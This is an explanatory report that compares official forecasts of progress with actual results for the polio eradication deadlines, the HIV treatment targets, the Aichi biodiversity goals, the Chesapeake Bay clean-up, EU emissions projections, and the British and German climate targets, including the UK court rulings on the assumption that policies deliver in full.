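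In 2026 the two countries have moved in opposite directions. Afghanistan had 15 cases by 11 August, 32 by late September (Xinhua, *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32*, 2026) and 42 a month later (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Six of the seven cases announced in September were in Kandahar and neighbouring Helmand, the area the Board had worried about. Afghan officials mostly blame the return of refugees from Pakistan.

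In July 2026, when Pakistan had recorded only three polio cases that year, WHO spoke of a "historic opportunity" to end the disease there and called the next six to twelve months critical (Ahmed, 2026, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*). Pakistan has since recorded three more cases, and five of the six were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026). Far fewer sewage samples have tested positive than in 2025, which supports the claim of progress, but similar hopes in 2023 lasted less than a year.

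The polio deadlines moved again in 2024. In July, the committee that advises WHO on the international spread of polio was still working towards certification of wild polio eradication by 2026 (WHO, *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2024). Four months later, WHO's *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024) gave the date as 2027. The date for type 2 vaccine-derived polio moved from 2028 to 2029.

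By January 2026, the aim for wild polio was to stop its spread during the year and certify later. There had been 48 cases by 24 October, compared with 52 in all of 2025, so that goal will almost certainly be missed. Certification by 2027 is also not achievable. The certifying commission now requires two years without any detection. It used to require three, and GPEI had counted on the change to keep the 2026 date feasible. Even if nobody finds the virus after December 2026, the two years would not end until December 2028.

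### Why trends fail near zero

Polio cases fell from 350,000 in 1988 to 719 in 2000. A straight line through those two figures would have reached zero nine days into 2001. A constant percentage fall is more realistic. Cases fell by about 40% a year over those twelve years, and at that pace they would have dropped below one a year in 2013, when there were actually 416.

The usual measures of progress also don't work for eradication campaigns, where the target is zero. The formula for the required annual rate of decline gives 100% however many years are left, because no smaller percentage fall would ever reach zero. Under the UN's rule for its development goals, a target counts as on track if the world is projected to cover 95% of the distance to it. The polio campaign had covered 99.8% of the distance by 2000, but 26 years later it still hadn't eradicated the disease.

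Polio cases are a poor guide to how much virus is around. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, the 12 cases of 2023 imply about 2,400 infections, and a place with 200 infections would have a 37% chance of no paralysed children. Smallpox was easier to track because almost everyone who caught it had a visible rash. WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in 2015, after more than a year without a wild case. In August 2016 doctors found paralysed children in Borno, in the north-east, and genetic tests showed that the virus had been spreading there undetected for years.

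WHO counted 30 wild polio cases in 2022 and 12 in 2023, a fall of 60%, but positive samples from sewage and from people without paralysis tripled over the same two years, from 63 to 189. More testing may explain some of the rise, but a forecaster who had looked at both series would have been less surprised by the 99 cases in 2024.

Another reason is that the last places are unlike the earlier ones. The fall in polio cases since 1988 came mostly from countries where vaccinators could reach nearly every child, and those countries now add nothing to the count. The Independent Monitoring Board reported that each full campaign in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in 2024 missed about 423,000 children. Communities there had been boycotting the vaccine to demand roads, jobs and clinics. In the year or so after the 2023 review, 15 policemen died while protecting the programme. Success in Brazil or China is weak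 evidence of how long it takes to solve problems like these.

Records from such places may also be unreliable. The first five Afghan children paralysed in 2023 had supposedly received between 16 and 28 doses of vaccine each. The Board found it implausible that all five could have caught polio after so many doses and asked for an outside audit. The auditors' interim findings mentioned reports that children's fingers had been falsely marked with the ink used to show that a child has been vaccinated.

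Low case counts are also unstable for a simpler reason. An infection will grow if each carrier passes it on to more than one other person, whether it starts with ten people or ten thousand, and babies are born every year without immunity. Polio cases fell from 140 in 2020 to six in 2021. They rose to 30 in 2022, when another fall like the previous year's would have ended the disease.

Forecasters who rely on trends can also be too pessimistic. India had between 500 and 900 polio cases a year from 2006 to 2009, and many specialists expected it to be among the last countries to stop the virus. It had 42 cases in 2010 and its last wild case in January 2011. Vaccinators had found ways to reach migrant families and newborns, and had switched to vaccines aimed at the types still in circulation. Forecasters would have had a better chance of predicting the drop from the share of children vaccinators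 were missing than from the trend in cases.

Like polio, Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from dirty water, has outlasted several target dates for its eradication. Cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2021, and there were still 15 in 2024. During the campaign, researchers found that dogs also carry the worm. The target date is now 2030.

### The HIV treatment targets

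HIV campaigners set a different kind of target, the number or share of people receiving drugs that keep the virus under control. WHO and UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, have set or helped governments set four big treatment targets.

| Target | Official verdict before the deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million people on treatment by 2005 | Would be missed (November 2005) | 1.3 million |
| 15 million by 2015 | Could be met (2013) | Met about nine months early |
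| 90-90-90 by 2020 | On track for 30 million on treatment (2017) | 84-87-90, with 27.5 million on treatment |
| 95-95-95 by 2025 | World off track to end AIDS by 2030 (2024) | 87-89-94 at the end of 2024 |

Under the 90-90-90 target, 90% of people with HIV should know that they have it, 90% of those should be on treatment, and 90% of those on treatment should have the virus suppressed. That amounts to viral suppression in 73% of everyone with HIV. Viral suppression had reached 66% by the end of 2020, and got to 73% only around the end of 2024. The 95-95-95 target requires 86%. To meet it, the share of people with HIV who know their status had to rise by eight percentage points in 2025, after rising by three over the previous four years.

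WHO launched the first target in December 2003, when about 400,000 people in poorer countries were on HIV treatment. That number had to grow more than sevenfold, to three million, in two years, in countries that often had few trained staff and no steady supply of the drugs. In November 2005 Jim Yong Kim, who ran WHO's HIV department, publicly apologised that the target would be missed. It was reached about two years late.

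In 2011 governments set a target of having 15 million people on HIV treatment by 2015. About 6.6 million were on treatment at the end of 2010, roughly a quarter more than a year earlier. Reaching the target required growth of only 18% a year. Clinics and supply lines already existed, generic drugs had become cheap, and the United States and the Global Fund were paying for much of the work. WHO revised its guidelines in 2010 and 2013 to recommend starting treatment earlier, which made millions more people eligible. In 2013 UNAIDS said the target could be met, and the trend supported that judgment.

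The target of 15 million was also easier to meet because it was a count, which could include whoever was easiest to reach. Later targets were shares close to 100%. To find 90% of people with HIV, a programme must eventually look for those who avoid clinics, for example because the law punishes gay sex or drug use. The HIV campaign then faced a milder form of the difficulty that polio eradication had met.

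The 2017 judgment is the clearest false reassurance in the series. Michel Sidibé, then head of UNAIDS, pointed to the success of 2015 and said the world was on track to have 30 million people on treatment by 2020. There were 19.5 million at the end of 2016, so the number had to rise by about 2.6 million a year, but it rose by about two million. Growth was already too slow in each of the three years before Covid-19 disrupted testing in 2020.

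Treating HIV was also easier than preventing it. The UN aimed for fewer than 500,000 new infections in 2020, and there were about 1.5 million. Donors can pay for pills and clinics but have less control over whether people infect each other.

### Raising money for the last push

Campaigns like these depend on donors who can stop giving. The United States has given over $4.8 billion to polio eradication. The Independent Monitoring Board reported that the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) was well short of the money it needed even before the United States cut its aid in 2025. Officials can raise money more easily for a final push than for a programme with no end in sight.

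The deadline also determines the budget. In April 2013, a few months after polio cases reached a record low in 2012, GPEI presented donors with a $5.5 billion plan to eradicate polio by 2018. Donors pledged about $4 billion. When GPEI later moved its end date from 2026 to 2029, the budget rose from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion. If GPEI had set a more cautious date at the start, it would have had to ask donors for more money for a more distant result.

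Announcements that success is near often include a request. In October 2026, when Afghan cases were at twice the previous year's total, The Sentinel reported that health agencies said eradication was within reach if the funding and access problems were solved. Such a statement can't be proved wrong, because there will always be a funding or access problem to blame.

None of this proves that officials said things they did not believe. Bad news can also raise money, since an outbreak justifies an emergency appeal, and WHO gained nothing obvious by apologising in 2005. But the incentive affects which questions officials answer publicly. When the Board warned in 2025 that the campaign needed fresh thinking, GPEI welcomed the report, agreed that losing donors would create "new challenges" and promised to work more efficiently, but did not say whether it still expected to meet its deadline.

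## Did official reviews foresee the failure of biodiversity and clean-water targets?

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, met in Japan's Aichi prefecture and adopted 20 targets, most of them due in 2020. They had just missed a goal set in 2002 to significantly slow the loss of biodiversity by 2010. The Aichi targets included halving the loss of natural habitats, preventing the extinction of known threatened species and protecting 17% of the world's land and 10% of its sea. The treaty's secretariat published an interim assessment in 2014 and a final one in 2020. Both reports divide the targets into almost the same elements and rate them on the same scale, so we can check most of the 2014 verdicts against those from 2020.

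### The ratings of 2014 and 2020

The Convention on Biological Diversity's interim assessment, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 4* (2014), divides the targets into 56 elements and rates progress on each. The convention's secretariat based the ratings on projected indicators, published research and countries' own reports. It rated five elements as on track to meet or exceed their targets, meaning that it expected success by 2020 if current trends continued. Another 33 were progressing too slowly, ten were making no significant progress and five were moving away from their targets. The secretariat could not rate the other three.

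The final assessment, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), found that the world had fully met none of the 20 targets and had achieved seven of their 60 elements. The number of elements had risen by four since 2014 because the secretariat had split the finance target into five parts. The table below omits that target. It also omits the three elements that had no rating in 2014, none of which the world achieved.

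| Rating in 2014 | Elements | Achieved, according to Outlook 5 | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track or better | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Progress at an insufficient rate | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| No significant progress | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Moving away from the target | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The off-track verdicts were right for 45 of 47 elements, though the true count could be slightly lower because Outlook 5 does not rate two of its elements. Four out of five on-track verdicts were also correct, but they look worse when examined individually.

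Two of the five concerned the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on sharing the profits from genetic resources such as medicinal plants. Countries had promised to have it in force and operational by 2015. When Outlook 4 came out, the Protocol was already due to enter into force on 12 October 2014, so rating the first promise as on track took little forecasting. The secretariat also rated the second promise, to make the Protocol operational, as on track. By July 2020, 126 countries had ratified the Protocol and 87 of them had the necessary national measures in place. One passage in Outlook 5 describes the Protocol as operational, but the report counts the target as only partially achieved because countries still had work to do.

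The third on-track verdict was for a promise that every country would have an up-to-date national biodiversity plan by the end of 2015. The secretariat expected about 90% of the countries it had information on to finish in time. Only 69 countries did, roughly a third of the treaty's members. Another 101 had finished by July 2020, and Outlook 5 counts the element as achieved. Judged against the original 2015 deadline, the on-track verdict was clearly a false reassurance.

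The fourth on-track verdict was that the world would protect 17% of its land, and the fifth was that knowledge about biodiversity would improve. The fifth had no number attached and could hardly have failed. Excluding the Protocol's entry into force, two of the other four on-track verdicts held.

One apparent false alarm was probably a correct warning. In 2014 the secretariat judged progress towards protecting 10% of the sea to be insufficient, but Outlook 5 later rated this element as achieved. The secretariat finished Outlook 5 before the deadline, when protected areas covered only about 7% of the sea, and it counted elements as achieved if it thought they were likely to succeed by the end of the year. The *Protected Planet Report 2020*, a UN-backed count published in 2021, put the figure at 7.7%. (It put land at 16.6%, with enough unreported areas to pass the 17% target.) That leaves only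 one false alarm, about identifying the worst invasive species and ranking them by priority.

With these corrections, the 2014 ratings were right for 48 of 51 elements. Rating every element off track would also have been right for 48, but the ratings were still informative. Two of the four elements rated on track succeeded, compared with one of the other 47.

The verdicts on whole targets were even more pessimistic. According to a later note by the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 2014 findings showed that only the target on the Nagoya Protocol was on track. The nineteen off-track verdicts were therefore correct, and the single on-track verdict was wrong.

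Yet Outlook 4 also describes most of the targets as "still achievable, if challenging to meet". In a foreword, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon wrote that the world could achieve them with concerted effort. Saying that targets can be met is compatible with any result, as was the polio programme's use of "achievable". A minister might have expected success after reading the foreword but would have expected failure after reading the ratings. The secretariat published no estimate of how likely governments were to make the extra effort.

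### Effort and results

The secretariat did correctly foresee a split between what governments were doing and what was happening to nature. In 2014 it projected a range of indicators to 2020. Indicators of government responses, such as the area of protected land, were rising fast, but the pressures on nature were also growing and its condition was getting worse. The secretariat suggested that conservation might take time to show results, or might be too weak to outweigh the growing pressures.

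Six years later, Outlook 5 again reported overwhelmingly positive trends in policies and actions, while most indicators of the pressures on nature and of its condition were getting significantly worse. All seven elements that it counts as achieved are forms of effort, and none is about the condition of a species or an ecosystem. Governments had listed invasive species, designated protected areas on land and at sea, brought a protocol into force, written plans, improved knowledge and doubled international funding.

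Counting effort appeals to governments because they control it and can report it within a year. A new national park enters the statistics as soon as a minister signs the decree, even if it has no rangers. The park's location matters too. The share of land under protection rose from about 10% to at least 15% between 2000 and 2020, but many of the sites that matter most for wildlife remained unprotected. In 2020 protected areas covered 44% of "key biodiversity areas", up from 29%.

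Counting effort also leaves out the pressures that work against it. International funding for biodiversity doubled, but governments spent far more on support for activities that harm it. Countries became better at identifying dangerous invasive species and removed many of them from islands, but new species kept arriving as fast as before. Companies used natural resources more efficiently, but total consumption grew by more than they saved. In each case, an assessor who looked only at the improvements would have judged the target on track.

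The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity cites an estimate that conservation saved 11 to 25 bird and mammal species from extinction after 2010, and that there would otherwise have been two to four times as many extinctions. Even so, progress was far off track, because the target was to prevent the extinction of all known threatened species, and species were on average still moving closer to extinction.

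The 2014 rating for forests, progress at an insufficient rate, was correct. Deforestation slowed by about a third compared with the previous decade, one of the better results of the period, but the target was to cut forest loss by at least half.

### What countries said about themselves

Governments also set national targets and rated their own progress. On average, they reported that 34% of these targets were on track, another 3% would be exceeded, half were progressing too slowly, and 12% were making no progress or going backwards. These ratings were much more positive than the global results. The world met none of the global targets and achieved about 12% of their elements.

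Many governments had set national targets that were easier than the Aichi targets, so they were not necessarily exaggerating their progress. Outlook 5 found that only 23% of national targets matched the Aichi targets well in scope and ambition, and that only about a tenth both matched them and were on track. For the target on public awareness, half of the countries that had assessed their progress expected to meet or exceed their national goals, but less than a quarter had a goal similar to the global one and were on track to meet it.

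The national goals did not add up to the global one, so every country could have truthfully reported success while the world failed. A reader has to check for this gap before using national judgments to judge a global goal.

### The Chesapeake Bay

The Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, shows what can happen when officials estimate results from effort. Nitrogen and phosphorus from farms, sewage and city streets wash into the bay and feed algae. When the algae rot, they use up the oxygen, and fish and crabs suffocate or leave. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the surrounding states have run a joint clean-up programme since 1983. In 1987 they promised to cut nitrogen and phosphorus by 40% by 2000, but they missed the deadline. They then promised to make the bay clean enough by 2010 to come off the federal list of polluted waters.

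In October 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised how the programme reported its progress. The programme had more than 100 measures but no way of combining them into an overall judgment. Its public reports mixed measurements from the water with estimates from a computer model. The auditors also found that the people running the clean-up wrote the reports on it, and that this had led to a rosier picture of the bay than the evidence may have warranted.

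The model had a legitimate use in estimating how much pollution would eventually reach the bay in a year of average weather, given the measures already in place. This avoided two problems with measurements. Rivers carry more pollution in wet years, so measurements vary with the weather. Some nitrogen also travels through groundwater for years or decades before it reaches the bay, so measurements today partly reflect how people farmed long ago.

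The model started with what the states reported, such as how many acres farmers had planted with winter crops that soak up leftover fertiliser. It then credited each acre with an assumed reduction in pollution. The result was largely a count of effort multiplied by assumptions, though it looked like a measurement because it was given in pounds of nitrogen. If farmers abandoned a practice, or if it worked less well on ordinary farms than in field trials, the model would overstate how much pollution in the water had fallen.

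After the audit, the programme began to report the bay's health separately from the restoration work. It still missed the 2010 deadline. That December the EPA set legal limits on pollution that required cutting nitrogen by about a quarter, and the states agreed to have 60% of the necessary measures in place by 2017 and all of them by 2025. The new deadline therefore applied to the measures, and officials used the model to judge whether the states had met it. The water could take much longer to recover.

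In its 2018 midpoint review, the EPA found that the region had passed the 60% mark for phosphorus and sediment but not for nitrogen. The warning about nitrogen was right, as the states had made a little under 60% of the required cut by 2023, according to the model. Phosphorus also fell short despite passing the 60% mark earlier, and only sediment was on course. The programme's leaders publicly accepted in October 2022 that they would miss the 2025 deadline, and in December 2025 they signed a revised agreement that moved it to 2040.

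The water improved less than one would expect from the model's figures. In the mid-1980s about 27% of the bay and its tidal rivers met water-quality standards. The share rose to about 42% in 2015–2017, then fell to about 30% in 2020–2022. The population around the bay and upstream grew by millions over those decades, so even holding pollution steady took work. But the programme's scientific advisers concluded in 2023 that efforts to reduce runoff from farms and towns were producing smaller cuts than expected, and that the model might be overstating their effect.

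Sewage plants were the main success, together meeting their 2025 limits about nine years early. Operators can measure what each plant discharges, and regulators can hold that plant responsible for it. The shortfall was mostly in runoff from fields, which nobody can measure this way, so officials had to rely on the model's assumptions.

### The biodiversity targets for 2030

In December 2022 the members of the biodiversity treaty replaced the Aichi targets with 23 new ones for 2030, in the Kunming-Montreal framework. The best-known is to protect 30% of the world's land and sea. To meet it from the 2020 levels given in Outlook 5, countries would have to expand protected land about six times as fast as they did between 2000 and 2020, and protected sea more than eleven times as fast.

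In July 2026, the Convention on Biological Diversity's official interim assessment, *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), warned that the world will miss the 2030 targets unless countries speed up rapidly. The secretariat has since published the full report, *State of Biodiversity Action*, as evidence for a formal review. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework* (2026) reported that this review was scheduled for October 2026 in Yerevan.

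The warning has the same form as the one in 2014, and the secretariat has a good record with such warnings. Some early results also support the warning. Countries broke their promise to identify their harmful subsidies by 2025, and they probably missed a 2025 finance milestone too.

As in 2014, the most encouraging figures measure effort. By the time of the review, 162 countries had set national targets aligned with the framework, whereas only about half had done so for the Aichi targets by 2020. The secretariat considers it too early to detect any effect on nature.

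The review puts governments' ratings of their own targets next to a score based on the indicators they submitted.

| Global target | National targets that governments rate on track or achieved | Indicator score |
|---|---|---|
| Protect 30% of land and sea | 50% | 25% |
| Halt human-caused extinctions of threatened species | 36% | 0% |
| Make consumption sustainable | 29% | 75% |
| Reform harmful subsidies | 26% | 33% |

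Across all 23 targets, governments' ratings of their progress have a correlation of only about 0.02 with the indicator scores, so the ratings are almost no guide to how the indicators are doing. Poor data may be part of the reason. For example, only 19% of the reporting countries supplied figures on consumption, so that target's high score could easily change, and many of the indicators record only whether a policy exists. These problems are less likely to explain the mismatch for the species target, which is one of the two with the most data (68% of countries supplied figures) and is the most directly concerned with whether wildlife survives. Governments rated more than a third of their national targets for species as on track or achieved, while the indicator score was zero.

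## How accurate are governments' claims that they will meet climate targets?

Governments project greenhouse gas emissions much as officials estimated pollution in the Chesapeake Bay, by combining what they know about the sources with assumptions about how well their policies will work. Many of the targets they judged this way fell due in 2010, 2012 or 2020, so we can compare the projections with the results. Many of these projections were too pessimistic, unlike the optimistic judgments described in earlier sections. Optimism appears mainly in plans for later targets, whose results are still years away.

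### How officials build a projection

An emissions projection starts with activity, such as how far people will drive or how much steel factories will make. Officials multiply each activity by the emissions it causes per unit, then subtract what they expect further policies to save:

projected emissions = sum of (activity × emissions per unit) − sum of (planned saving × share delivered)

*Energy and emissions projections*, from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, relies on assumptions about economic growth, fuel prices, electricity generation costs and population. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if no policy fails. In September 2026, Carbon Brief's *UK policy* page reported that the government now expects aviation emissions in 2050 to be 50% higher than it had previously thought.

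EU countries have to make clear which policies their emissions projections count. They report a projection "with existing measures", which counts only policies that the government has adopted or put into effect. They may add one "with additional measures", which also counts planned policies with a realistic chance of adoption. If a country meets its target only in the second projection, its success depends on policies that the government has not yet adopted.

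Small errors in these assumptions can remove most of an expected saving. Suppose a country's cars travel 400 billion kilometres a year and emit 150 grams per kilometre, or 60 million tonnes in all. Officials expect a quarter of the driving to be electric by 2030, which would save 15 million tonnes. If traffic grows by 10% and only 15% of the driving is electric, emissions will fall only to 56 million tonnes, a saving of about 4 million.

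Officials can most easily be too optimistic about the share of planned savings that policies will deliver, because leaving it out of the calculation amounts to assuming 100%. If a plan has ten policies, each with a 90% chance of delivering its full saving, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten deliver in full is only 35%. A plan that just reaches its target if every policy delivers in full will therefore probably miss it, unless some policies save more than expected or ministers add new ones.

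### Projections for 2010 and the results

The best check on official projections is the European Environment Agency's *Projections in hindsight* (2015). In 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2011, EU governments had to submit projections of their greenhouse gas emissions for 2010. The agency compared 83 "with existing measures" projections from these submissions to the emissions those governments later reported.

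| Year submitted | Countries | Projections that were too high | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 13 | 12 | 5.5% |
| 2007 | 20 | 20 | 10.2% |
| 2009 | 24 | 19 | 6.7% |
| 2011 | 26 | 11 | 1.7% |

The averages are based on combined emissions, so countries with larger emissions count for more. The United Kingdom was within 4% in all four rounds, and Germany was within 1% in the three it took part in. The median country, however, overestimated by about 10% in each of the first three rounds. The average rose in 2007 partly because Bulgaria, France, Romania and Spain, which all overestimated considerably, had submitted nothing in 2005.

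Officials prepared the last round of forecasts during 2010 itself, so its small average error is weak evidence that they can forecast accurately. Even then, Portugal's figure was 21% too high and Romania's was 63% too high.

An error of 10% in emissions is large compared with most targets. If a country is heading for a 20% cut and its officials overestimate its emissions by 10%, they will project a cut of only 12%. Overestimates like this cause false alarms, and the agency found that countries generally made more progress towards their targets than they had projected.

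One important reason was the recession that began in 2008. Officials had assumed economic growth that did not happen, and Romanian officials were still overestimating national income by 17% in their 2011 submission. Projections with existing measures also leave out policies adopted later, so they should overestimate emissions somewhat if governments keep adding policies. The agency could not separate these causes because governments had not explained enough about how they produced their figures.

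The study's 51 overestimates out of 57 in the first three rounds are weaker evidence of general pessimism than they seem. One recession affected nearly all the countries in the same few years, so the errors were not independent. If Europe's economy had boomed instead, the same officials using the same methods might have underestimated emissions almost everywhere. The sample is also incomplete, because governments failed to submit 23 of the 106 required projections.

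The agency found a more basic problem in projections of air pollutants, which EU governments reported under a separate law. In some years, a third of the countries submitted their legal limit for 2010 as their projection. Britain did this from 2002 to 2006, which the agency suggested might have reflected a political feeling that the country would comply. A country that submits its limit as its projection will always appear on track, because it has assumed success. For sulphur dioxide, these projections turned out to be far too high, as every member state's emissions ended up well below its limit.

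NewClimate Institute's *Evaluating climate change mitigation progress under adopted policies* projected 2030 emissions for the G20, a group of large economies, from the policies in force in 2021. The result was 15% lower than an equivalent projection from 2015. Both figures are forecasts, so the comparison shows how far a projection can move in six years but doesn't show whether either is right.

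### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 limits emissions over five-year periods. Parliament approves each limit, called a carbon budget, years in advance, and the responsible minister must prepare policies that will enable the country to meet it. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that reports to Parliament each year on progress. The government and the Committee therefore each make an official judgment about every budget.

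Britain has met all three carbon budgets that have ended, which cover 2008 to 2022. It met the first with 36 million tonnes to spare and the second with 384 million. (This section gives all greenhouse gas emissions as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) The UK government (2015) expected to meet the second and third budgets, and it did.

Only part of that success was due to policy. In 2019 the Committee advised ministers not to carry forward the surplus from the second budget, because the surplus came mainly from the financial crisis and changes in accounting. The third budget included 2020, when the pandemic lowered emissions by keeping people at home.

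In 2015, officials were much more pessimistic about the fourth budget, which covers 2023 to 2027. They expected emissions to exceed the limit by 187 million tonnes, or about a tenth. A year earlier they had put the gap at 133 million, but much of the increase came from a new way of calculating emissions from land use. In 2018 the Committee told Parliament that the country was not on course to meet the fourth and fifth budgets and would miss them without new policies and firmer delivery of existing ones.

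Both warnings now look like false alarms. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) finds the UK "well on track" for the fourth budget, because emissions in 2025 were already below the yearly average needed over the remaining years. It also finds credible policies in place for the fifth, and later government projections show both budgets being met.

The warnings, though, were conditional. The 2015 figure showed what would happen if ministers did nothing more, so it was not a forecast of whether Britain would meet the budget. Ministers did take further action, and with government support, power companies closed the last coal plants and built many more wind and solar farms. The electricity sector has provided almost half of the country's emissions cuts since 2008. The pandemic and high energy prices also reduced emissions, so policy was not the only cause.

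The fourth and fifth budgets were also fairly easy, because Parliament set them when the goal for 2050 was an 80% cut from 1990 levels. In 2019 it replaced that goal with net zero, which means the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. The Committee says Britain must now beat both budgets comfortably to be ready for the sixth, which covers 2033 to 2037. The disputes over whether the government was truthful about its prospects have mostly concerned the sixth.

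### The assumption of full delivery

In October 2021 the government published its Net Zero Strategy, a set of policies for meeting the budgets up to the sixth. Three campaign groups, Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project, challenged it in court. According to the High Court's *FoE v BEIS summary* (2022), officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could measure would achieve 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, assuming that every one of those policies delivered in full. They expected other policies, whose effects they had not quantified, to make up the rest.

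The strategy did not disclose the 5% gap to Parliament. The minister who approved it did not know how much each policy was supposed to reduce emissions, because the briefing gave only the total. The briefing also did not explain which policies would fill the gap.

The court accepted that ministers could rely on judgement instead of numbers for the last part of the 100%. But the Act makes the minister responsible for deciding whether the policies will work, and the minister cannot weigh the risk of failure without knowing how much each policy is expected to contribute. The judge ruled the strategy unlawful in July 2022 and ordered the government to present a new report by the end of March 2023.

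The judgment in the second case, *Friends of the Earth and Ors v SSDESNZ* (Sheldon, 2024), quotes the private briefings that Grant Shapps received while the government was preparing that report. Shapps had become the responsible minister in October 2022. Officials told him that the planned savings were enough to meet the budgets if all policies were "delivered in full", and put those words in bold. They also warned of growing risks and of little or no margin for the later targets.

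According to a chart in an annex to the same briefing, officials had medium or higher confidence in just over half of the savings needed for the sixth budget, and low or very low confidence in the rest. Three weeks later, officials added that the share of savings they could quantify might fall from 95% to about 85%, which would triple the gap.

With only the policies already in force or close to it, officials projected that Britain would emit 1,958 million tonnes over the five years of the sixth carbon budget. The limit is 965 million, so new policies had to save 993 million. If they delivered 90% of the better-rated half of those savings and 50% of the other half, Britain would exceed the budget by about 31%. These rates are invented, but they are not extreme for policies with such ratings.

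In early 2023 departments had to rate each policy red, amber or green for its chances of delivery, and estimate how far any barriers would delay or reduce its savings. The exercise could therefore have shown ministers which savings to discount. But for any policy rated amber or worse, the instructions were worded in favour of counting the savings. Departments were asked to "explain why Ministers can still treat these projected savings as deliverable". They were also asked for a plan to get the policy back to green, or for other remedies, and for more detail where the rating was lower or the saving larger.

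Shapps approved the new plan in March 2023, and the campaigners sued again. In May 2024 the court ruled his decision irrational because he had assumed that all the policies would deliver in full, which the evidence did not justify (Linklaters, *UK High Court rules approval of government's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan was unlawful*). The judge added that if Shapps had expected some policies to fall short, his briefing did not give him enough information to tell which. The government had to produce another plan within twelve months (Cornerstone Barristers, *High Court finds the UK's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan Unlawful*, 2024).

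In both rulings, the court judged how ministers had reached their conclusion, so Britain could still meet the sixth budget, which runs until 2037. The findings are valuable because outsiders rarely see the private ratings behind a confident public plan. Readers could not have known from the plan alone that officials had low confidence in nearly half of the savings a few months earlier.

### The government and the Committee in 2026

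A new government published the replacement, DESNZ's *Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan*, in October 2025. The rulings have changed what the government publishes. The plan lists the expected emissions savings from each policy in about 185 pages of tables and summarises how confident officials are in each sector.

The government says it is confident in the total. It considers each policy's savings credible, with delivery risks already taken into account, and says it has measures ready to ensure that each policy delivers at least the stated amount. The Committee disagrees with much of this. It judges that credible plans, or plans with only some risks, cover about three-fifths of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. The plan meets the budget on paper, but largely through measures that the Committee rates as very risky or insufficient. For example, it relies on machines and other engineered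 methods to remove 17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year in the mid-2030s. These methods remove almost none today, and the plan does not specify which technologies or policies will achieve the increase.

The Committee also found that the plan counts savings from social and technological changes that happen without government action, with much of the savings coming from the use of artificial intelligence to save energy. The plan leaves out similar changes that could raise emissions, such as the electricity that artificial intelligence consumes. Counting both would be reasonable, but counting only the favourable changes biases the projection towards lower emissions.

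Some early results differ from the plan. Power stations emitted about 8 million tonnes a year more in 2024 and 2025 than the plan's pathway assumed. Planes and fuel producers emitted less than assumed, which partly offset the excess.

The two verdicts differ most on the 2030 target. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, Britain promised to cut emissions by 68% from their 1990 level. The government says it "is committed to delivering" this target, but its plan reaches only 65%, according to the campaign group Zero Hour's *A Breakdown of the 2026 Climate Change Committee's Emissions Report* (2026). The government's commitment is a statement of intention, and readers would be misled if they took it as a judgment that Britain is on track.

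The Committee expects less, because it finds that credible plans cover 44% of the cuts Britain needs by 2030 and plans with some risks cover another 15%. If all the plans in these two groups work and no others do, emissions will be 60% below their 1990 level. Of the cuts needed, another 19% rely on plans with significant risks, 4% have insufficient plans and 17% have no plan.

The rate of emissions cuts now required supports the Committee's verdict. Emissions have to fall by about 6.5% a year to get from 407 million tonnes in 2025 to 291 million in 2030, but they fell by 1.8% in 2025. The Committee still thinks that Britain could reach the target if electric cars and heat pumps sold much faster, so its verdict again depends on what ministers do.

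So far the Committee has been right to expect that the early budgets would be met and too pessimistic about the fourth. There are no results yet for the targets on which it and the government disagree most. The Committee does revise its judgments as the evidence changes. In 2023 it reported "markedly less" confidence in the targets from 2030 onwards than a year earlier (Holder, *Climate Change Committee warns UK has 'lost' its global net zero leadership*). Its 2026 estimate of emissions in 2030 is 11 million tonnes lower than its 2025 estimate.

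### Germany's unexpected success

In 2007 the German government set a target of cutting emissions by 40% between 1990 and 2020. By 2014 its officials expected a cut of only about 33% under existing policies, and ministers adopted an extra programme to close the gap. In early 2018 the parties forming a new government acknowledged that Germany would still fall short, and official reports in 2018 and 2019 projected a cut of about 32%.

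Then the pandemic closed offices, factories and airports. In March 2021, the Federal Environment Agency's first estimate was that 2020 emissions were 40.8% below their 1990 level, enough to meet the target that the government had publicly given up on.

The agency attributed a little over a third of that year's fall to the pandemic. Agora Energiewende, a Berlin think tank, put the share at about two-thirds. On either estimate, Germany would have narrowly missed the target without the pandemic, with emissions about 38% or 39% below the 1990 level. In 2021 emissions rose above the target level.

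The officials' prediction of a miss counts as a false alarm, but this does not show that their method was poor. A prediction can be the best reading of the evidence and still turn out wrong. A forecaster in 2018 could not have known that a new virus would appear two years later. Even one who had allowed for a small chance of a worldwide shock would have raised the chance of success only slightly and still predicted a miss.

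The officials' projection of a 32% cut was too pessimistic, although they would have been right that Germany would miss its target if the pandemic had not happened. Without the pandemic, the cut would have been six or seven percentage points larger than projected, and by 2019 emissions were already about 35% below the 1990 level. The price of permits to emit carbon dioxide in the EU had risen from about €6 a tonne in 2017 to about €25 in 2019, after governments agreed to reduce the surplus of permits, and gas had become cheap. Power companies burned much less coal as a result, and officials had underestimated how quickly they would switch.

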